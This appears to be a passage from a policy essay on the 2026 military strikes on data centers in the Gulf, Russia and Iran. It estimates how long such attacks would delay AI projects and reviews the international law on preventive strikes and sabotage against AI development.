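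Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings it attacked. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of buildings far enough apart that one accident should not disable two zones. Iran damaged several zones in Bahrain, more than the system was designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In mid-September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. The buildings were out of action for more than six months, but *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas,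 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions by the time of the announcement, using backups or data they could still reach.

A missile destroyed a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March while the bank was processing military salaries, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*. Online banking stopped working, but The Jerusalem Post reported that the disruption had begun a day earlier with an apparent cyberattack, so the missile did not cause the whole outage.

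The attack that came closest to an AI project hit Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school, on 6 April. Sharif University of Technology (2026) said an American-Israeli airstrike had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its computing center. The university had spent two years training Persian-language AI models. Its president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the enemy had bombed the center because it "did not want us to achieve AI technology", according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*.

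If Tajrishi is right, this was the first known attack on an AI project because of its AI work, but the evidence is thin. Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility for the strike, and a student newsletter said the bombed parts of the campus were used for drone research (The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026)). Iran's science minister said the war had affected more than 30 universities, and other strikes had hit a photonics laboratory and a satellite laboratory, so the attackers do not seem to have singled out AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the strike delayed the university's models.

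### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine's attacks are more informative about AI hardware, because Yandex, an internet company often compared to Google, trains its language models in the data centers that Ukraine hit. Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers in September, and Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Two shut down completely and the third lost several modules.

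Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one site and moving its work to the other five. After the third strike, it had no spare capacity left. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that users in at least six countries had trouble with services such as taxis, payments and email. Many consumer services began to return within days, and Yandex arranged for three competitors to take on its cloud customers' work. An industry source thought replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

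By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the rest, all of which belonged to customers without backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)).

Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI, were all at the targeted sites. In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 16 October), Connor Martin expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further, because the supercomputers run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days later, Yandex said the machines were undamaged and that it had moved all three to new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). Yandex had a reason to play down its losses, but if its account is accurate, the strikes did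 not cause the loss Martin expected.

The strikes probably still delayed some of Yandex's training. Its statement of 26 October, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), described the supercomputers as not yet back online. Two of them had been at Sasovo, which shut down on 8 October, so they had probably been idle for more than two weeks. An attacker can therefore interrupt training without destroying any chips, but only until the owner finds another building with enough power and cooling.

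### How AI projects differ from nuclear sites

A nuclear program's most valuable product is its fissile material, which nobody can copy. If Iran had lost its highly enriched uranium, it would have had to enrich more. A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can copy them like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Bombing the data center where the model was trained would not destroy it if the developer had a copy in another city. Copies stored elsewhere would also preserve the developer's code and the saved versions of an unfinished training run.

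The AWS and Yandex customers who lost data had stored it only in the damaged places. AI companies have a reason to limit the number of copies of a model, since each one gives spies another chance to steal it. But a single well-guarded copy at a distant site would be enough for the model to survive a strike.

A large AI company usually has computing capacity in several places and can rent more. Yandex's supercomputers do not depend on one another, so the company could install them at different sites. In this respect an AI project looks more like Iran's enrichment program, with its several plants, than like the single reactors at Osiraq and al-Kibar.

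However, a large AI training run would probably be harder to move than the ordinary business software that most of the AWS customers were running. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, of the US Naval War College, write for the Modern War Institute that a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack, and that many existing data centers may be impractical to convert. A developer that lost its main training site would need space in another AI data center, which other customers would probably already be using. It might have to outbid them, or its government might have to order them to make room.

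Replacing equipment could be harder for an AI project than for a centrifuge program. Iran built its own centrifuges and had thousands of spares when Stuxnet struck, but AI developers depend on chips that very few companies can make. Russia can't freely buy the chips in Yandex's supercomputers, so destroying those chips might have done lasting harm. American developers could buy replacements more easily than Chinese developers could, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

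Knowledge would survive an attack on a data center at least as well as it survives an attack on a nuclear plant. AI researchers rarely work beside the machines they use, and they can reach a new data center over a network as easily as the old one. They also record much of what they know in code. After the strike on Sharif University, Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, wrote that his country's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete". His statement was partly defiance, since the university had just lost decades of research data. But its staff were still there, and a mathematics professor taught an online class from the ruins the next day.

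Governments ran the nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, whereas private companies run most leading AI projects, and some rent computing abroad. Iran bombed buildings in the Emirates and Bahrain to hurt an American company. A government that attacked a rival's AI project in a third country would likewise be attacking that country. Destroying one company's computing would also leave its competitors free to continue, and they might be only a few months behind. An attacker that wanted to stop American AI development would therefore have to hit several companies at about the same time.

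Private owners may be easier to scare off than governments. SMEX reports that a British operator, Pure DC, paused all its investments in the region after one of its Emirati sites was damaged. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued in May that it was a mistake to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. By the autumn, though, the Emirates were reportedly reviewing their plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. Amazon is replacing its damaged equipment, and Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast but kept its development plans (Meduza, *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers*, 2026). So far the attacks seem to have influenced where companies build more than whether they build.

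### An estimate of the delay

The simple model used earlier for nuclear programs calculates the delay as the time needed to rebuild minus the time gained by greater effort. An AI project can also recover without rebuilding, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A project that loses half its computing can therefore reach the same capability once its algorithms are twice as efficient as it would otherwise have needed.

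If x is the share of computing lost and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, then

delay in years = ln[1 / (1 − x)] / ln g

If a project loses half, this gives a delay of ln 2 / ln 6 years, or about 4.6 months. A project that loses 80% needs a fivefold improvement, which takes ln 5 / ln 6 years, or about 11 months. The estimate of sixfold gains is uncertain, so the table also shows the delay if gains are half or twice as large.

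| Share of computing lost | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year | Twelvefold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 months | 1.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 80% | 17.6 months | 10.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 90% | 25.2 months | 15.4 months | 11.1 months |

At sixfold gains a year, each halving of the remaining computing adds 4.6 months of delay. Destroying the first half of a project's computing therefore causes no more delay than destroying half of what is left. An attacker that plans to destroy 95% but manages only 80% delays the project by 11 months instead of 20. Missing a few sites is therefore a serious setback for the attacker, as it was for the United States in Iraq in 1991.

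The formula assumes that research continues at its old pace, which probably overestimates how quickly the project would recover. Jared Kaplan thinks better algorithms have dominated recent gains, which supports treating them as the main way to recover. But he also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a project that lost its chips would also be less able to find algorithms that make up for the loss.

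Slower research can make the delay much longer. Suppose a project is 12 months from its goal when an attack destroys half its computing. At the old pace of research, it would now need 16.6 months, a delay of 4.6 months. If research slows by a quarter, the work takes about 22 months and the delay grows to 10. If research slows by half, the work takes 33 months and the delay is 21. The project could limit the slowdown by dropping its least promising experiments or by moving chips from paying customers to its researchers. Nobody has measured how much research would slow after such a loss, and this uncertainty matters more than the exact rate of efficiency gains.

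Renting or rebuilding would shorten the delay. If the project rented enough computing to replace half of what it lost, it would have 75% of its original capacity, and the delay would fall from 4.6 months to 1.9. If a project lost 80% of its computing but replaced all of it in six months, the time suggested for replacing Yandex's equipment, the loss of computing would delay it by at most about six months, and slower research during that time would add to the delay. A frontier AI project could take longer to replace its chips because it would need far more of them than Yandex.

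A project can also train for longer on fewer chips. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. With 20,000 chips, the same training would take just under five months, so losing 80% of the chips would add about four months instead of 11. This counts only the final training run. Experiments, failed runs and serving customers also need computing, and the longer run would leave less for them.

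These figures suggest that a successful attack on half of a project's computing would delay it by between a few months and two years, depending mostly on how the attack affected research. The lower end is closer to the delay from Stuxnet than to the many years that Israeli officials claimed for the strikes on Osiraq and Iran. As with nuclear programs, the attack might lead the target's government to spend more on the project, which would shorten the delay.

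### Why strikes might still work

AI computing is becoming more concentrated. Vogt and Kollars list several large American campuses that companies are building or planning, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. They expect a single training run to need up to a gigawatt soon. If a few dozen such campuses come to hold most of a country's AI capacity, an attacker would have a manageable number of targets. The campuses are easy to find, cannot move, and depend on power and cooling that may be as exposed as the chips.

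Attacking such a site could also be very cheap compared with building it. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American energy company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone", according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. One small drone is unlikely to destroy a whole campus, since even the strike on Kaluga left part of a much smaller site working. But hundreds of drones might disable a campus, and companies have so far designed data centers to keep out intruders rather than aircraft.

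Yandex's experience shows that the effects of damage can suddenly become much worse once spare capacity runs out. The company had prepared for losing one site and could not cope with losing three in four days. A government planning to attack AI would probably try to hit many sites at once, which Iran did not do to Amazon. AWS customers could move to undamaged regions around the world. If an attack destroyed AI data centers across a whole country, the developers there would all be looking for replacements at the same time.

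Those replacements would be scarce because so few companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. After the attacks on just three Yandex sites, Russian companies told the newspaper Kommersant that large numbers of servers would be nearly impossible to get before the end of the year. Sanctions partly caused that shortage, but a much larger loss could cause a similar one in countries that can buy chips freely.

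An attacker that also stopped the production of chips could make the damage last for years. But it would cut off the supply to everyone who buys those chips, probably including its own allies and AI companies. Stopping production would also have little immediate effect on a project that already had the chips it needed. China and the United States would both have to consider that the other might have larger stocks.

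Even a short delay could help an attacker a great deal. If the United States and China are only months apart in AI, a delay of five months could change which of them reaches a decisive capability first. Delaying an enrichment program does not offer the same advantage, because Israel was not racing Iran to build its first bomb. This may be the best argument that bombing data centers could achieve something, but it holds only if the attacker's own projects escape retaliation. If each side destroyed half of the other's computing capacity, both would be delayed and neither would gain on the other.

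Some governments might want both sides to reach superintelligence later, because they fear it no matter who builds it. A delay of a few months would help them only if they used the time to reach an agreement, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly hoped to do with Iran. Bombing a rival's most valuable industry would make that agreement harder to negotiate.

Vogt and Kollars add that most American and Chinese data centers are inside those countries' own borders, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". The attacks of 2026 don't show what would happen there, because Amazon's buildings in the Gulf were within easy reach of Iranian drones and Ukraine was already bombing Russia every week. Producing the longer delays in the table would require striking many places inside a nuclear-armed country.

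### Whether an attack would drive AI projects into secrecy

After Israel bombed Osiraq, Iraq moved its nuclear work to places that inspectors did not know about. In 2026, Yandex responded to attacks by moving its supercomputers, and its public statement described their new locations only as "new computing sites". Other Russian data centers began buying equipment to protect themselves from drones, according to The Insider. These steps toward protection and concealment were milder than Iraq's, and no company or state is known to have hidden an entire AI project because of the attacks.

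The largest projects would be hard to hide. A campus that uses several gigawatts needs power lines or gas pipelines that are visible in satellite images, and it gives off a lot of heat. Its owners would probably find it easier to add air defenses or spread their chips over more sites than to hide it. Either would make another attack harder, and spreading out the chips would also make it harder for outsiders to tell how much computing power a project had.

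Hiding a project would become easier as algorithms improved. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 17,000 in a year and fewer than 3,000 in two years. A government could put 3,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, much as it could hide a small centrifuge plant. A hidden project would normally lag far behind projects run in the open, which would use the same algorithms with much more computing power. But if attacks had stopped the large projects everywhere, a small hidden one might be the most advanced in the world.

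Secrecy would harm a private company's business, because the company needs customers and investors and recruits researchers who often want to publish or change jobs. A government project has fewer of these constraints, so an attack would be most likely to drive AI development into secrecy if it led the target's government to take over the work.

A takeover could also end much of the current outside scrutiny, such as tests of released products and visits by independent evaluators. A military project under threat of attack would have good reason to refuse both, much as Iran has kept inspectors away from its uranium. The attacker might delay the project by several months but afterwards know less about how soon it would succeed and whether the developers were taking care to keep their AI under control, a concern that may have prompted the attack.

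## What international law makes of preventive strikes, nuclear and AI

Most international lawyers think that Israel broke international law when it bombed Osiraq, and that Israel and the United States broke it when they bombed Iran. Governments condemned the raid on Osiraq but said little about the one on al-Kibar and were divided over Iran, so the law may have changed. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI projects, so a government that wanted to justify one would have to rely on the same general rules on the use of force.

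### Three views of when self-defense begins

Middle East Eye reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions on when a state may lawfully use force. Some lawyers think it may do so only after an attack has occurred. Others think it may also act against an imminent attack, and a few think it may act against a more distant threat, especially one to its existence.

China and Mexico took the strictest view in the UN debates on Osiraq, arguing that Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack and that nobody had attacked Israel. Ruys (2018), in *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, leans toward this view. He would let a state intercept an attack that its enemy has already set in motion, but he doubts that any older right to act sooner survived the Charter. The International Court of Justice has not settled the question. In a 1986 case between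 Nicaragua and the United States, it gave no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue.

In 1981, Britain, Sierra Leone and Niger accepted, openly or by implication, that a state may use force to prevent an imminent attack, but they denied that Israel had faced one.

Israel argued for a wider right, telling the United Nations that self-defense had to take account of the speed and power of nuclear weapons. The lawyer Neil Kaplan supported this view in 1982. He accepted that an Iraqi nuclear attack was not imminent, but thought Israel could act because such an attack might have destroyed the country. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 made a similar case for acting early against grave threats, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

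Michael Schmitt, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, has tried to adapt the imminence rule without abandoning it. In *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), he applies a test he first proposed in 2003. Under that test, a state may strike early only if its enemy intends to attack and is able to, and the last chance to stop the attack will soon pass. He considers a strike that fails any of these conditions preventive and therefore unlawful. The test depends less on when the attack would come than on when the last chance to stop it would pass.

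### The arguments over Osiraq and Iran

In *Self-Defense in International Law* (1995), Timothy McCormack argues from the UN Charter's drafting history and later practice that states kept a right of anticipatory self-defense. He concludes that Israel's raid on Osiraq was legitimate in the circumstances. Most lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense disagree with him about the raid. Matt Nydell, for example, accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted a bomb and that Israel could not expect to stop it peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful, because Israel had acted to keep Iraq from gaining political and military power in the future.

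In *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, D'Amato (1983) defended the raid without relying on self-defense. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and he argued that Israel had taken no territory and had left Iraq's government in power. He added that keeping nuclear weapons from Iraq, which was then waging an aggressive war against Iran, could serve the UN's purposes even if Israel acted selfishly. He thought Israel should pay Iraq for the reactor and for the people killed in the raid.

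Ruys answers that the Charter's drafters meant Article 2(4) to cover all force between states, however limited. D'Amato's reading would also let an attacker decide for itself that destroying a foreign building served the UN's purposes. Yet D'Amato interpreted the right of self-defense strictly, because he feared that in some future crisis a clear rule against anticipatory attacks might be all that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from annihilating each other.

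Milanovic called Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 "almost certainly illegal". Schmitt found the case harder to judge. He cited decades of threats by Iran's leaders to destroy Israel as evidence of intent, and argued that a state making such threats should bear the risk that others believe them. He was willing to count a weapon that Iran might soon have built and hidden underground as evidence of capability. He had more trouble with the last-chance condition, because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack. He concluded that lawyers could make a respectable case either way, though the case for Israel needed a generous reading of every condition.

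Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025) that Israel failed even a flexible test, because Iran showed no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack on anyone. This objection is hard to answer, since Schmitt's 2003 formula required an enemy "irrevocably committed" to attacking, and US intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided even to build a weapon. Some lawyers still defend the attacks. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, also in Articles of War, argues that Israel lawfully responded to an imminent attack.

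Another defense is that the attackers were already at war with Iran and needed no new justification. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein defended the Osiraq raid similarly, arguing that Iraq had never made peace with Israel. Lewis and Zengerle (2026), in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*, report that the State Department's top lawyer described the 2026 campaign as the continuation of an ongoing conflict. Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran were at war before June 2025, but he thinks that attacking nuclear sites after a lull in the fighting changed the conflict enough to need its own justification. Without a limit like this, one exchange of missiles could be used to justify attacks on a rival's research for years.

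### Whether state practice has changed the rule

Customary international law develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. An attack that breaks the existing rule can help create a new one, but only if the attacker claims a legal right and other states come to share that view. The International Court of Justice explained this in the Nicaragua case, and added that it could not attribute legal views to states that had not expressed them. The ban on force is especially hard to change. Gill notes that lawyers widely regard it as a peremptory norm, one from which states may not depart, so nearly the whole international community would have to accept a new exception.

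Israel did claim a legal right in 1981, and other governments rejected it. Ruys finds that no state supported the raid. The Security Council condemned it in Resolution 487, and the General Assembly later did the same by 109 votes to two, with 34 abstentions. Some governments may have objected mainly because the IAEA had vouched for the reactor. But many attacked the legal claim itself, including Sweden, which warned that Israel's reading would extend self-defense to every conceivable future danger. Governments disagreed about whether a state may act against an imminent attack, and the debates left that question open.

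The near-silence over al-Kibar is better evidence of change. After Israel admitted in 2018 that it had carried out the raid, the legal scholar Elena Chachko suggested that the muted response might show some willingness to accept such attacks in extreme circumstances, but she warned against assuming that silent states had agreed. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018) that the silence had no legal effect because Israel had never offered a legal justification.

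Chachko cited a draft conclusion by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under it, states' silence over time may count as acceptance if they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. She thought the strike itself might have called for a reaction. Heller's position is stronger, since other governments could not accept a legal claim that Israel had not made. Many of them eventually objected, when the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 states, condemned the strike in 2012 as a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter".

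Some scholars of nonproliferation nevertheless argue that attacks on nuclear sites are becoming normal. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactors at least seven times between 1984 and 1988 without drawing significant condemnation. No government is known to have complained to the United Nations or the IAEA when the United States bombed Iraqi reactors in 1991. Diplomats spent more than a decade discussing a ban on such attacks but never agreed on one. In these scholars' view, governments have kept the law loose because some want to be able to bomb a suspicious program.

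This argument is more persuasive about politics than about law. A government may stay silent because it dislikes the target, depends on the attacker or has more urgent concerns. Its silence makes the next attack politically easier, but does not show that it considered the earlier one lawful. Iraq and the United States also bombed those reactors during wars that had begun for other reasons, so the cases provide little evidence of a right to start a war.

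Reactions to the attacks on Iran were closer to acceptance, because the attackers claimed self-defense and some Western governments supported them. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* describes a "momentous gap" in 2026 between international lawyers, who broadly agreed that the attack was illegal, and the many governments that responded mildly or even favorably.

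Even so, the attackers did not claim a right to use force against distant threats. Israel called the threat imminent in its 2025 letter to the Security Council, and the United States cited the defense of Israel and an existing conflict. A separate Just Security article says the US government has never adopted preventive self-defense as a legal theory. In 2003, a year after publishing its new strategy, the Bush administration justified invading Iraq by pointing to earlier Security Council resolutions.

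The record therefore does not show that states have accepted a right to destroy a program because it may become dangerous. But the law may be changing through a broader reading of "imminent". If governments keep tolerating attacks that rely on that reading, an attacker can claim to obey the old rule while acting much as Israel did in 1981. In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt defends adapting the rule to new weapons but insists that no state may use force "solely because another State is about to acquire a threatening capability".

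### Rules on nuclear facilities and cyber sabotage

The IAEA General Conference resolutions against attacks on nuclear facilities, which Grossi cited in June 2025, carry political weight but do not bind states as a treaty would. They also cover only facilities devoted to peaceful purposes, and an attacker will usually deny that its target is peaceful.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits wartime attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military targets, if the attack might release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

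The only nuclear facilities that Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers are "nuclear electrical generating stations". It would not have protected the Osiraq research reactor or the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It would cover the power plant at Bushehr, where attacks hit the grounds in 2026, but Iran and the United States have signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Israel has not signed it.

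The closest thing to a legal ruling on Stuxnet is the Tallinn Manual, which binds no state. The manual counts a cyber operation that physically damages objects, such as centrifuges, as a use of force. Only some of its experts thought the damage was enough to make Stuxnet an armed attack as well, the graver category that entitles the victim to respond with force. They made an exception if the attackers could justify the operation as anticipatory self-defense.

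The same distinction would apply to covert sabotage of AI. Malware that wrecked a data center's cooling system would resemble Stuxnet, but corrupting a training run, as fast16 corrupted engineers' calculations, might not count as force. It could still violate the target state's sovereignty. Schmitt reports that some governments set a lower threshold and would treat a cyber operation with nationwide economic consequences as an armed attack. Sabotage of a country's largest AI companies might have such consequences.

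### Whether building AI could justify an attack

Building an AI system is not an armed attack, however dangerous the system might become, because training a model involves no force against anyone. Developing nuclear weapons is not an armed attack either. Ruys notes that no general rule of international law forbids it, although parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to do it. Governments have made no comparable promise not to develop superintelligence.

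Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". In their view, the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself by preserving a balance of power. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

Governments may come to see it that way, but the argument does not fit present law. The Charter refers to force and armed attack rather than "act of war", and it gives no state a right to fight because a rival is becoming more powerful. Nydell rejected Israel's case over Osiraq for much the same reason.

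An attacker would have a better legal case under Schmitt's test. Suppose a government learned that a rival's AI systems had begun designing their successors, and expected the rival to be able to disable the government's nuclear forces within months. The government could plausibly argue that this was its last chance to act. Schmitt would also let it act on less certain evidence when the possible harm was catastrophic.

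The government would still have to show that its rival intended to attack. The United States and China compete for power, but neither threatens to eliminate the other in the way Iran's leaders threatened Israel, and a company may want superintelligence mainly to sell it. Without evidence of hostile intent, the strike would be preventive. The government's case would be stronger if the rival announced that it would use its AI to disarm other countries, or began military preparations to do so.

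The Charter also restricts the threats on which MAIM depends. Article 2(4) prohibits threatening force as well as using it, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A state that threatened to bomb any data center running an intelligence recursion would therefore probably breach the Charter just by making the threat. It could lawfully discuss its concerns and demand inspections, but not back those demands with a threat of unlawful force. Threatening sabotage too mild to count as force would not breach Article 2(4), though the sabotage itself might break other rules.

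### A danger that nobody intends

Losing control of an AI system is a different kind of danger, because its developers would be among the victims. The law of self-defense fits this case poorly, since nobody would be planning an attack.

A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it could reach the coast. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later discussed the case as an example of necessity.

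Nobody intended the oil spill, just as nobody would intend a loss of control over AI, and the ship belonged to a private company. But Britain bombed an abandoned wreck at sea, whereas an attack on a data center would hit a working industry in another country. Under the Commission's rules, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is such a norm, as most lawyers think, necessity could not excuse an air strike.

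Necessity might excuse sabotage that did not amount to force. But a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which would be a serious obstacle for a government whose own companies were racing to build the same technology. The state would also have to show that the peril was imminent, but experts disagree about whether developers will lose control of AI at all.

Gill suggests that governments sometimes excuse an attack they still regard as unlawful. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing in the Kosovo crisis of 1999 and perhaps the al-Kibar raid. In each case, he thinks, there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the attacker did no more than the emergency required. Governments might similarly excuse a strike on one isolated AI project whose developers had ignored repeated warnings. A campaign against dozens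 of American or Chinese data centers would be much harder to excuse.

### Private owners and the Security Council

Private ownership would not make a data center easier to attack lawfully. A missile that hits a company's building also hits the territory of the state where the building stands, so that state could claim self-defense against the attacker. This would be true even if the company came from a third country, as Amazon did when Iran bombed its buildings in the Gulf.

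The attacker also could not assume that the company was acting for its government. Under the Commission's rules, a state is responsible for private conduct that it directs or controls, but not merely because a company operates on its territory. The United States and some other governments claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unable or unwilling to stop them. That claim depends on an actual or imminent armed attack by the group, and developing a product does not meet that condition.

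The Security Council could authorize a strike on an AI project without waiting for an attack. Under Secretary-General Kofi Annan, the UN said that advocates of preventive war should take their evidence to the Council. If the Council declined to act, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, the UN said in a passage quoted by Iranians.Global. This is reasonable advice about a reactor that is years from producing plutonium, but it is less convincing for an AI project that might succeed within months, because the Council's deliberations could use up much of that time.

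The veto is a greater obstacle. The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies, and either could block a resolution against its own. Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes, so the Security Council could realistically authorize force only against a project that none of the five wanted to protect.

A treaty banning superintelligence would not solve this problem. Its members might accept inspections, penalties, and perhaps some use of force on their own territory. But Article 103 gives obligations under the UN Charter priority over those under other treaties, so members could not grant one another a right to bomb a country that had never joined.

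### Data centers as targets during a war

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A government that starts an illegal war can therefore choose lawful targets, but that does not make the war legal.

A data center is a lawful target if its present or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to Iran's strikes of March 2026. The building itself has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between Amazon and the US military is not enough. It is also not enough that the center once trained a model that soldiers now use elsewhere. An attacker in doubt about a building's military use must treat the building as civilian.

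Many data centers serve both military and civilian customers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker does not have to weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss and call off the strike if it would be excessive.

In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers take the stricter view that attacks on data centers are generally prohibited. They argue that a bomb cannot single out the military servers, and that losing the civilian ones could disrupt hospitals, water supplies and humanitarian aid. They want governments to house military computing separately. This would protect civilians better, but it would also make military data centers easier to identify and attack.

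These rules would restrict an attack meant to prevent superintelligence even if the two countries were at war. A data center training a model for the enemy's armed forces could be a lawful target, but a commercial project that might someday make the enemy dominant probably would not be, because the military advantage of destroying it would be speculative.
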